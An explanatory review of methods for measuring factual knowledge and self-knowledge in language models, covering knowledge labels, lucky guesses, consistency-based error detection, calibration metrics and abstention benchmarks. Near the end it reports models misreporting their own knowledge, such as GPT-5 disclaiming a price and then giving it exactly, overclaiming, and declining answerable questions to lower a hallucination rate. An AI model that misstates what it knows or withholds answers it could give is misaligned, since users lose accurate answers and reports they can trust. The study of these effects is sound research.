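Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this objection with a much smaller hint. They gave a model the first token of the right answer and let it continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. The hint does carry information, since someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris.

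They therefore compared the right first token with a wrong one that began the same type of answer and had been about equally probable, such as "L" for London. If the hint only narrowed the options, the model should continue both with equal confidence. Four models continued the right one more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is good evidence that the models had stored some of the answers, but in many cases the hint may have helped mainly by narrowing the options.

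Sok and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B retry the questions it had got wrong, without a hint, using step-by-step reasoning and 16 attempts per question. It succeeded at least once on 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. The two methods tend to recover the same facts, which would be surprising if the first token simply revealed the answers.

### When to report "not recalled under these prompts"

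Researchers should report nearly every "unknown" label as "not recalled under these prompts", because asking a bare question in one direction, however many times, shows nothing more. That result is enough to predict whether the model will answer similar questions in the same setting, but it doesn't justify calling a fact "new to the model", as studies of fine-tuning on new knowledge often do. The model may already have stored some of the facts these studies label Unknown, in which case the training partly made old facts easier to recall.

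A researcher can learn more by taking a sample of the unknown questions and testing each fact with its source passage, with the question asked in the other direction, and with thinking. For 100 facts, the two passage tests need only 1,600 responses. If the model answers correctly with the passage, that supports "stored but not recalled", provided that the passage doesn't make the answer easy to guess. If the model answers correctly only with thinking, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have inferred the answer. Multiple-choice questions can also help, but with four options, a model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter right.

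If every test fails, a researcher can report only that they found no sign of the fact. The report should always give the conditions with the label, for example "not recalled in 170 answers to one direct question, with ten exemplar sets and no thinking".

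## Lucky guesses and consistent errors

Besides missing facts that the model holds, the test can label a fact "known" when the model only guessed it. In the WeaklyKnown example from Gekhman and colleagues, the model may weakly associate Scott McGrew with journalism, or it may have guessed several common occupations, one of which happened to match the answer key.

### How often a guess succeeds

After four exemplars about people's occupations, a model can guess common occupations even if it has learned nothing about the fifth person. Suppose it guesses right 5% of the time at the sampling temperature. The chance of at least one right answer in 160 independent samples is 1 − 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 99.97%, so SliCK will almost certainly count the question as known. If a model spread its guesses evenly over 20 countries, almost every place in those countries would count as known, even though the model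 couldn't tell one place from another.

A threshold of "right more than half the time" rejects nearly all of these 5% guesses, but it doesn't help when the right answer is the model's default guess. If greedy decoding returns "United States" for any place the model hasn't learned about, all ten greedy answers will be right for every such place in the United States, and SliCK will label those questions HighlyKnown.

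Two of SliCK's relations show how hard it is to estimate the effect from the labels alone. The counts are for PaLM 2-M.

| Question | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is a place located in? | 4,387 | 2,628 | 511 | 364 | 7,890 |
| Where was a person born? | 369 | 1,884 | 1,498 | 4,170 | 7,921 |

Only 4.6% of the country questions are Unknown, compared with 52.6% of the birthplace questions. Guessing could explain part of this gap, because there are only about 200 countries but many thousands of towns. But the model may also have learned more about countries, since texts about a place usually mention its country, while few texts about a person mention the birthplace. Grading could also widen the gap, because a birthplace can be given as a village, a city or a region, and exact match counts only the one in the answer key as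 correct. All three would produce a gap in the same direction, so we can't tell from its size how much is due to knowledge and how much to guessing.

The HighlyKnown column is a little more informative. A model that ignored the place name would give the same greedy answer to every question that followed the same exemplars, so it could be right all ten times only for places in one country. PaLM 2-M was right all ten times on 56% of these questions. Unless more than half of the places were in a single country, it must have used something about the place, though possibly only the language of its name.

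### Guesses based on a name

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has learned where Lindgren was born or because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) looked for facts that GPT-2 XL, an older model, completes correctly without having learned them. They examined 1,209 correct completions that other researchers had used to study how models recall stored facts. For 510 of them, the model had probably relied on a shortcut. In another check, they found 365 about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorized the facts.

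Saynova and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models prompts about invented people, whose details no model can have learned. They counted a prediction as confident if it was among the model's three most probable for at least five wordings of the prompt. They had more than 8,000 examples for each model, even after keeping only confident predictions they could trace to a single kind of shortcut. A model can therefore give the same answer across several wordings and still be guessing, because the name stays the same in all of them.

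### Measuring the guesses

The most direct way to account for lucky guesses is to ask the same question about invented subjects, using the same exemplar sets, and record how often the model gives each answer. If the right answer to the real question makes up 5% of these baseline answers, 160 samples about the real subject would include about eight right ones by luck. Fourteen or more would occur by luck only about 3% of the time. Eight right answers would be no evidence of knowledge, but 30 would be strong evidence. This calculation assumes independent samples, and one exemplar set may strongly favour a particular guess, so it is safer to compare the real and invented subjects separately for each set.

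Removing the subject from the question is simpler than inventing one, but it reveals only the answers that the wording suggests. To detect guesses based on a name, the invented subjects need names similar to the real one, such as other Swedish-sounding names in place of Astrid Lindgren. If the model answers "Sweden" for 90% of those, the question is too easy to guess, and it would be better to ask for the town.

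Researchers can also make lucky answers less likely by avoiding relations that are easy to guess. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) excludes relations whose answers often follow from shallow patterns and uses questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates instead. Results for those relations may not apply to others.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compared random wrong options in multiple-choice tests with ones close to the right answer. Scores were much lower with the close options. For an Iranian person's birthplace, for example, these were other major Iranian cities, so a model couldn't succeed just by linking a Persian name with Iran. The 100-option test by Wu and colleagues, which takes its wrong answers from the same relation, could be open to the same kind of guessing.

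### KaRR, a score with a built-in baseline

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, include the baseline in the score itself. Their Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio, or KaRR, measures how much more probable the right answer becomes when the prompt contains both the subject and the relation. For a subject s, a relation r and a right answer o, the formula is

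KaRR = √[ P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) ].

In their example, s is Shakespeare, r is occupation and o is playwright. P(o | s, r) is the probability that the model continues a prompt such as "Shakespeare worked as a" with "playwright" or a synonym. P(o | s) is the average probability of that answer when the prompt names Shakespeare but uses other relations, as in "Shakespeare married a". P(o | r) is the average when the prompt is about occupations but names other people, such as Thomas Edison. All three probabilities combine several names and wordings. The square root of the product is the geometric mean of the two ratios.

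If the model just defaults to a common answer, it gives that answer about as often for other subjects, so the second ratio is close to 1. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Case | Subject and relation given | Only subject given | Only relation given | KaRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has learned that Edith Vane founded Larkmoor Observatory | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 200 |
| The model guesses that a place is in the United States | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2.9 |
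| The model has learned that a place is in the United States | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 8.1 |

Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its KaRR is above 22. They chose this threshold so that the share of facts GPT2-XL "knew" matched human judgments on a sample of 200. The model's near-certain answer in the last row would fail, since even a probability of 1 would raise its KaRR only to 8.2. A ratio like this protects against guesses of common answers, but it can also reject real knowledge when the right answer is common.

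To test the protection, Dong and colleagues made false facts by replacing right answers with common wrong ones. KaRR accepted 1.94% of them as known, while an older test, which checks whether the answer is among the model's top ten, accepted 64.29%. Averaging the answer's probability over several prompts accepted none of the false facts, but with the cutoff Dong and colleagues used, it accepted only about 7.5% of the true facts, compared with 16.9% for KaRR. KaRR also agreed better with human ratings of what the model knew, with a rank correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.32 for averaging.

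The false facts contained answers that the wording alone made likely, so this test doesn't show how KaRR scores guesses based on names. A Swedish-sounding name makes "Sweden" more probable than it is for the average person, and KaRR could partly count that increase as knowledge. KaRR also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. For those services, a researcher can estimate a similar ratio by sampling answers about real and invented subjects.

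### Agreement without an answer key

Lucky guesses are a problem only when answers are scored against an answer key. There usually isn't one when a deployed model answers a new question, so a program estimating whether the answer is right can only compare the model's answers with one another.

Semantic entropy is a common way to do this. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it in *Nature* in 2024 to detect false answers at scale. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a typical version.

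1. Sample several answers to the question, for example five at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A separate language model checks whether one answer implies the other, and two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Estimate each group's probability. The simplest estimate is the group's share of the answers. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the group.
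4. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of a group and the sum includes every group.

Suppose a model answers the Toledo question ten times. It writes "Punta Gorda" four times, "The capital is Punta Gorda" twice, "Belmopan" three times and "Dangriga" once. The first two wordings mean the same thing, so they form one group, and the three groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33, or about 1.30 bits. Without grouping by meaning it would be 1.85 bits, because the program would count the two wordings as different answers. Ten identical answers would have an entropy of zero, and ten answers with different meanings would have an entropy of 3.32 bits.

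A program can then compare the entropy with a cutoff. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a very small Qwen model chose options D, A, B, D and C in five attempts at one question. The entropy was 1.92 bits, above the cutoff of 1.34, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered correctly.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, applied a similar idea to longer texts. It compares each sentence of a response with several other responses to the same prompt. If those responses contradict the sentence or don't support it, the method treats it as probably false. SelfCheckGPT doesn't need a database or the model's probabilities, so it also works with commercial chat models.

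Neither method checks answers against the truth, so ten answers of "Belmopan" get the same score as ten answers of "Punta Gorda". Consistency alone measures how settled the model is on an answer, and a researcher needs an outside source to establish whether that answer is correct. A model trained to state confidence that matches its consistency would state equal confidence in both cases.

### How often consistent answers are wrong

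Consistency is still useful, because a model's answers tend to agree more often when they are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are well calibrated in this way. On the four datasets it tested, the share of samples that agreed in meaning was close to the share of answers with that level of agreement that were correct.

Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 slightly different wordings for each person and settings that nearly eliminated random variation. GPT-4 gave the right date 54.4% of the time, but 90.8% of the time when all 32 wordings produced the same date. Falcon-7B, a small open model, was perfectly consistent for 20 people and right about only one of them. These models are from 2023, but the contrast shows that the same level of consistency can go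 with very different accuracy in different models.

Agreement can be much less reliable on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The analysis used 50 samples per question. At least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. A smaller version of the model gave consistent answers less often, and when it reasoned step by step, only 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Part of the agreement came from the position of the options, which can't happen with an open question about a capital or birthplace, so the 48% is not a good estimate of the error rate for fact recall.

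Larger models don't seem to avoid consistent errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same thing. They tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions. In larger models, other errors were much rarer, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of these models' mistakes, which makes agreement less useful for finding those mistakes.

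Reasoning has a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with reasoning on and off. Each model had the same weights in both conditions, so differences between models can't explain the results. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, the probability rose from 65% to 77%. This makes a reasoning model's wrong answers harder to recognise from disagreement. But reasoning also prevented many errors. On average, the share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The tests didn't include simple factual questions, where the effect could differ.

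A consistent error doesn't prove that the model lacks the right answer either. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that models had repeatedly answered correctly, then added a preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project. Some answers then became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these errors were highly certain, meaning that their certainty passed the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range of 9% to 43%. These figures aren't comparable to Ding's 48%, which is the share of consistent answers that were wrong rather than the share of errors that were certain.

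Simhi and colleagues also found that many of the same questions produced highly certain errors after a quite different preamble, about two students preparing for a test. For one Llama model on TriviaQA, the two sets of errors overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Such errors aren't just noise, and a "known" label based on ordinary few-shot prompts can't rule them out.

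### What detects consistent errors

Tan and colleagues tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The score in this table is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Each range covers all four models and both sets of questions.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
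|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe of the model's internal values | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe combined with a probe of a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy can score below chance because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some right answers vary. The detector then rates those right answers as more likely to be wrong than the errors. *The Confidence Manifold* found a less extreme version of this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where semantic entropy scored 0.58 and probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

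Tan and colleagues added a second model because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They feed the first model's answer to the second model, and a probe uses the second model's internal values to estimate whether the answer is right. Training the probe requires answers already marked right or wrong.

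A second model can improve the score even if it isn't better than the first. For Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, a probe of its own internal values scored 0.825 and a probe of a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.813, but together they scored 0.845. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen as the second model, the score rose to 0.869, but the best combination used only the larger model's probe, so the method no longer measured what the first model could tell about its own answer.

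Comparing the text of different models' answers can also help when a model's internal values aren't available. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) did this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks that require longer answers. When a model gave consistent answers, the other models disagreed with it more if it was wrong. Adding this disagreement to the usual consistency score made the score a better guide to when a model should abstain.

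A second model can't replace an answer key, because both models may have learned the same misconception. Ding found that two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would predict, even though different companies developed them. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) therefore looks for outside evidence when a model's answers to a medical question all agree. The model first writes search queries for evidence that could support other answers or contradict the agreed one. The system retrieves documents with those queries and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers several more times, with an instruction that it may change its answer but doesn't have to.

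## Testing whether the model itself can tell what it knows

Catching a consistent error takes a probe, a second model or a search, so it doesn't show whether the model itself could have flagged the error. To test self-knowledge, researchers must have the model report whether it can answer a question, then score that report against the known/unknown label, which the model never sees.

### Ways to get a report

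| Method | When | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Usually before the answer | Whether the model says that it knows the answer |
| Stated probability | Before or after the answer | A number, such as 70%, for the chance that the model's answer is right |
| Abstention | In place of an answer | Whether the model answers or declines |
| P(True) | After the answer | The probability the model gives to "true" when it sees its own answer again |
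| P(IK) | Before the answer | The output of an extra component trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly |

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", and the use of P(True) on a model's own answers.

It can be unclear what a model's stated probability refers to, even though a probability seems the most informative kind of report. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models to state their confidence after each response and to report 0 if they hadn't answered. Depending on the model, only 7% to 80% of abstentions came with a 0. Some models reported values such as 0.95, which probably expressed confidence in the decision to decline. A researcher who took that number as confidence in an answer would wrongly conclude that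 the model was overconfident.

Reports also depend on the options available. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", their largest model chose it too rarely, and its accuracy and calibration got worse. A model might also choose an "I don't know" option too rarely.

It is best to collect labels and reports with separate prompts, so that earlier answers can't influence the report. Settings such as thinking should be the same for both.

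### Scoring the report against the labels

Suppose a researcher has 60 questions labelled known and 40 labelled unknown for one model. Before each question, the researcher asks the model whether it knows the answer.

| Label | Model says "I know" | Model says "I don't know" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Unknown | 18 | 22 | 40 |

- The hit rate is the share of known questions that the model claims to know: 54/60 = 90%.
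- The false-alarm rate is the share of unknown questions that it claims to know: 18/40 = 45%.
- The agreement is the share of all reports that match the labels: (54 + 22)/100 = 76%.

The 76% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always said "I know" would reach 60%. Agreement also depends on the mix of questions. With 95 known questions and 5 unknown ones, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give about 88% agreement, which is worse than the 95% for always saying "I know". The gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate avoids these problems, because it is 45 percentage points for both mixes and zero for any model that always gives the same report.

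Errors in the labels would also keep even a model with perfect self-knowledge slightly below 100%. Some of the 18 false alarms may concern facts that the model has stored but couldn't recall under the labelling prompts, and some of the 54 hits may be lucky guesses. When the model gets a question right only half the time, neither "yes" nor "no" is clearly correct. A researcher can leave such borderline questions out, or ask the model for a probability and compare it with the share of right answers.

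### Willingness to guess and the ability to discriminate

Now suppose the researcher tells the same model to say "I know" only if it is certain. It then answers "I know" to 33 of the 60 known questions and 4 of the 40 unknown ones. The hit rate falls from 90% to 55% and agreement drops to 69%, although the fall in the false-alarm rate from 45% to 10% makes the model look much more honest.

Both results could come from the same ability to tell known questions from unknown ones. Suppose each question produces an internal confidence score, and the model says "I know" when the score is above a cutoff. If the scores for known and unknown questions follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres about 1.4 standard deviations apart, a low cutoff gives the first pair of rates and a high cutoff gives the second. On this account, the instruction changed only how readily the model claims to know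 an answer.

Researchers measure discrimination separately with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen known question has a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In this example AUROC is about 0.84, whichever cutoff the model uses. Calculating it requires graded reports, such as stated probabilities, because yes-or-no reports give only one point on the curve, though a researcher can find more points by making the instruction stricter or looser.

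Calibration is a different property again. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the reports into groups, often ten, by stated confidence, and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of reports in group b and N is the total. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

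The next table compares two imaginary models that each answer the 60 known questions correctly and the 40 unknown ones wrongly.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every question | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 90% for every known question, 80% for every unknown one | 0.38 | 1 | 0.26 |

The model that always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which answers to trust. The other model's numbers are far too high for the unknown questions, yet a user who rejected every answer below 85% would avoid every error. The Brier scores are nearly equal, so reporting only this score would hide the difference. Rescaling the numbers can correct poor calibration, but it can't create discrimination.

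### P(True) and P(IK) in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Those models are long out of date, but the study established much of the method.

Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, though the examples improved AUROC less. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, because the model could take into account how consistent they were. If the question was who the third president of the United States was, the five answers might be James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington, and Thomas Jefferson twice. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall.

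P(IK) requires training. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1, using a prompt with ten exemplars. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. They trained the model, together with an added output layer, to predict the label from the question alone. The best prediction for that question is 20/30, or 67%, so the training target was the share of sampled answers that were right. This share is very close to P_Correct at temperature 1.

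Lucky guesses can inflate this target, as they can other labels based on counting right answers. The researcher Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number up to 100 would be right about 75% of the time if it picked a number at random.

The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model. A question counted as known if more than half of the sampled answers to it were right.

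| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Short Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

P(IK) was very well calibrated on trivia. After training on trivia alone, it could still somewhat distinguish questions the model could answer from those it couldn't on the other tasks, but its probabilities there were mostly too low. It also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions came without source material. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

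These results don't establish self-knowledge, because a model could predict its own success by learning which questions are hard for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with different training data. They looked only at test questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only A answered correctly and 41% on those that only B did. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 41% and 48%. The P(IK) scores therefore contained some information specific to each model, but not much.

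In a second test, they trained each model to predict which questions the other could answer. Model B predicted A's successes as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. Model A was worse than B at predicting B's successes, at 0.846 compared with 0.872. Most of each model's ability to predict its own successes therefore came from something that another model could also learn. A test of self-knowledge should include this comparison, since only an advantage over an outside predictor is evidence that a model has special information about itself.

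### Questions that nobody can answer

Many tests of self-knowledge don't use known/unknown labels. For SelfAware, the 2023 test mentioned at the start, Yin and colleagues collected questions from websites such as Quora and kept 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable, such as whether you would rather be shot into space or explore the deepest depths of the sea. They added 2,337 answerable questions and used a program to detect uncertainty in models' responses by comparing them with typical expressions of doubt.

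The F1 score combines the share of a model's uncertain responses that were to unanswerable questions with the share of unanswerable questions that received uncertain responses. GPT-4 scored 75.5% and two human volunteers averaged 84.9%, each on samples of 100 questions. A model that expressed uncertainty about every question in the full set would score 47%.

SelfAware treats uncertainty about an answerable question as a mistake. But GPT-4 got fewer than half of the answerable questions right, and for the rest "I don't know" would have been accurate. A model could also score well by recognising speculative or philosophical wording, without being able to tell which facts it has learned.

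*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of unanswerable questions. It has more than 35,000 from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, unclear wording or missing details. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A response counts as abstention if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty or points out the problem. A small Llama model graded the responses and matched human judgments on 88% of a sample.

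The 20 models in the study, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in some datasets and on almost none in others. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to abstention on average. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were based on. They sometimes expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognise that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. Low abstention is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise unanswerable questions.

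Even a model that knew more couldn't answer most of these questions. For example, nobody can work out the dog's dose without its weight. The main exception is questions about events after the model's training, which a newer model might be able to answer.

### Questions that a particular model can't answer

In September 2026, Şenol and colleagues published EHQ-3000, which comes closer to testing the limits of a particular model's knowledge. It has 750 questions of each of four types: invented people, places and works; events after the model's training; very obscure facts; and documents with the requested detail blacked out. They turned reasoning off for all 14 models. In the table, "restraint" is the share of responses that declined or hedged, and "calibration" is 1 minus the ECE of the unhedged answers. The overall score also includes the share of responses that made no unhedged false statement.

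| Model | Restraint | Calibration | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

These are the models with the highest and lowest overall scores, and three from in between. Claude 4.5 Haiku held back the most, but its confidence in the answers it did give was much less accurate than Claude 5 Sonnet's. GPT-5.4-mini seldom held back, yet it had the second-best calibration of the 14 models. The correlation between restraint and calibration was 0.33, with a margin of error that included zero, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

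Şenol and colleagues classified questions as "unknown" by type instead of testing each model. On the obscure facts, 24% of the responses were correct and unhedged, and the restraint score counts these as failures to hold back. Only the document questions had answerable counterparts, in which the researchers restored the missing detail. On these pairs, the models held back 97% of the time when the detail was missing and answered correctly 99% of the time when it was there. For the other types, the test measures false alarms but not hits, in the terms of the worked example, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect restraint score.

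In a check of 560 responses, the automatic grading underestimated restraint by 0.14 on average compared with human graders, and the size of the error differed between model families. Small differences between models in the table may therefore not be real.

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses invented subjects to avoid doubt about which questions a model can't answer. Released in June 2026, it contains 62,411 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", that don't appear in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text. Any response that doesn't abstain counts as a hallucination. Among the six models that answered the full set, the hallucination rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The average was 16.2% when models were asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when they were asked what the name meant. The same model could therefore seem to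 have good or poor self-knowledge depending on whether the question implied that the thing existed.

Jung and Gonen also asked about real concepts, and the models that abstained most on invented concepts tended to abstain more on real ones. At least part of the difference between models therefore comes from how readily they decline to answer in general, so Llama's 7.3% doesn't prove that it is ten times better than Gemma at telling real concepts from invented ones.

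*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares each report with the model's own performance. In its knowledge-boundary test, a model answers a difficult science or general question and is then asked whether it thinks it knows how to solve it. The score is the share of reports that match the result, which is the same as agreement in the worked example and has the same flaw. A model that could answer only 20% of the questions would score 80% by always answering no. A separate confidence test uses ECE, so the same model would get a perfect score by always reporting 20% confidence.

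The study, from September 2026, tested 18 models, mostly from 2025, and 36 people. Even the weakest of three human groups scored 50.6% higher on "self-awareness" than the median model. In the human comparison, this category consisted of the knowledge-boundary test and a test of recognising one's own writing, on which the researchers set the human score at 100%. The 50.6% gap therefore doesn't show how much better people were at judging their own knowledge.

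In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (November 2026), the most informative of these recent studies, Qian, Wang and colleagues examined whether a model's reports can show which past events it already knows about. This matters in finance, where a model may seem to predict an old share price that it has memorized. They collected 2,226 dated facts about American inflation, interest rates, share prices and similar figures from 1999 to 2026.

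The researchers first asked a model to choose the correct value from four options, or from three for Federal Reserve decisions. A separate prompt listed each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and the value as a best guess. The researchers measured knowledge on only 1,340 of the facts, leaving out those that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

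| Model | Right answers | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 knew the most and claimed far less than it knew. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, and then "guessed" the exact figure, $55.51. Qwen3-8B claimed to know most of the facts but did only slightly better than chance. The gap between what GPT-5 knew and what it claimed is a little smaller than the table suggests, because the claims column covers all 2,226 facts and the first column covers only 1,340. On those 1,340 facts, GPT-5 claimed to know about 45%.

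In the terms of the worked example, GPT-5 had a hit rate of roughly 50% to 55% and a false-alarm rate just under 10%. Its reports contain real information, but it uses a strict cutoff. This may be reasonable, because recognising a price among four options is easier than recalling it. A model that can only recognise the price could honestly say "I do not know this value".

Qian and colleagues also showed that an instruction can easily change the reports. When they asked GPT-5 to predict each value without giving a date for the prediction, it claimed prior knowledge 39% of the time. When they told it to answer as if it were the end of the previous month, that figure fell to 1%, but accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, overclaimed knowledge of recent events. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge at a high rate until early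 2023.

### What the AA-Omniscience figures measure

The most current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The company's "hallucination rate" is

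incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the company reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November), it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

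These differences matter to users, who will get many more false answers from a model with a rate of 59% than from one with a rate of 4% if both miss the same number of questions. But they don't show that the model at 4% is better at telling what it knows. The model in the worked example discriminates equally well under both instructions, yet its rate changes. Suppose it answers whenever it would say "I know", and gets the known questions right and the unknown ones wrong. With the looser instruction, it gives 18 wrong answers and declines 28 questions, for a rate of 18/46, or 39%. With the stricter instruction, it gives 4 wrong answers and declines 63, for a rate of 4/67, or 6%.

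Declining a question the model could answer correctly even improves the rate, because the question is added to the denominator as "not attempted". A model that never answered would have a rate of 0%. The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones, so declining such a question lowers the score. But a model that never answered would still score zero, which would place it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper.

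Accuracy can help to interpret the rate. In the example, accuracy falls from 54% to 33% under the stricter instruction, which shows how many questions the model declines that it could have got right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. That is a better sign than a lower rate alone, but GPT-6 Astra may know more than GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, it could match the older model's accuracy while declining questions it would have got right.

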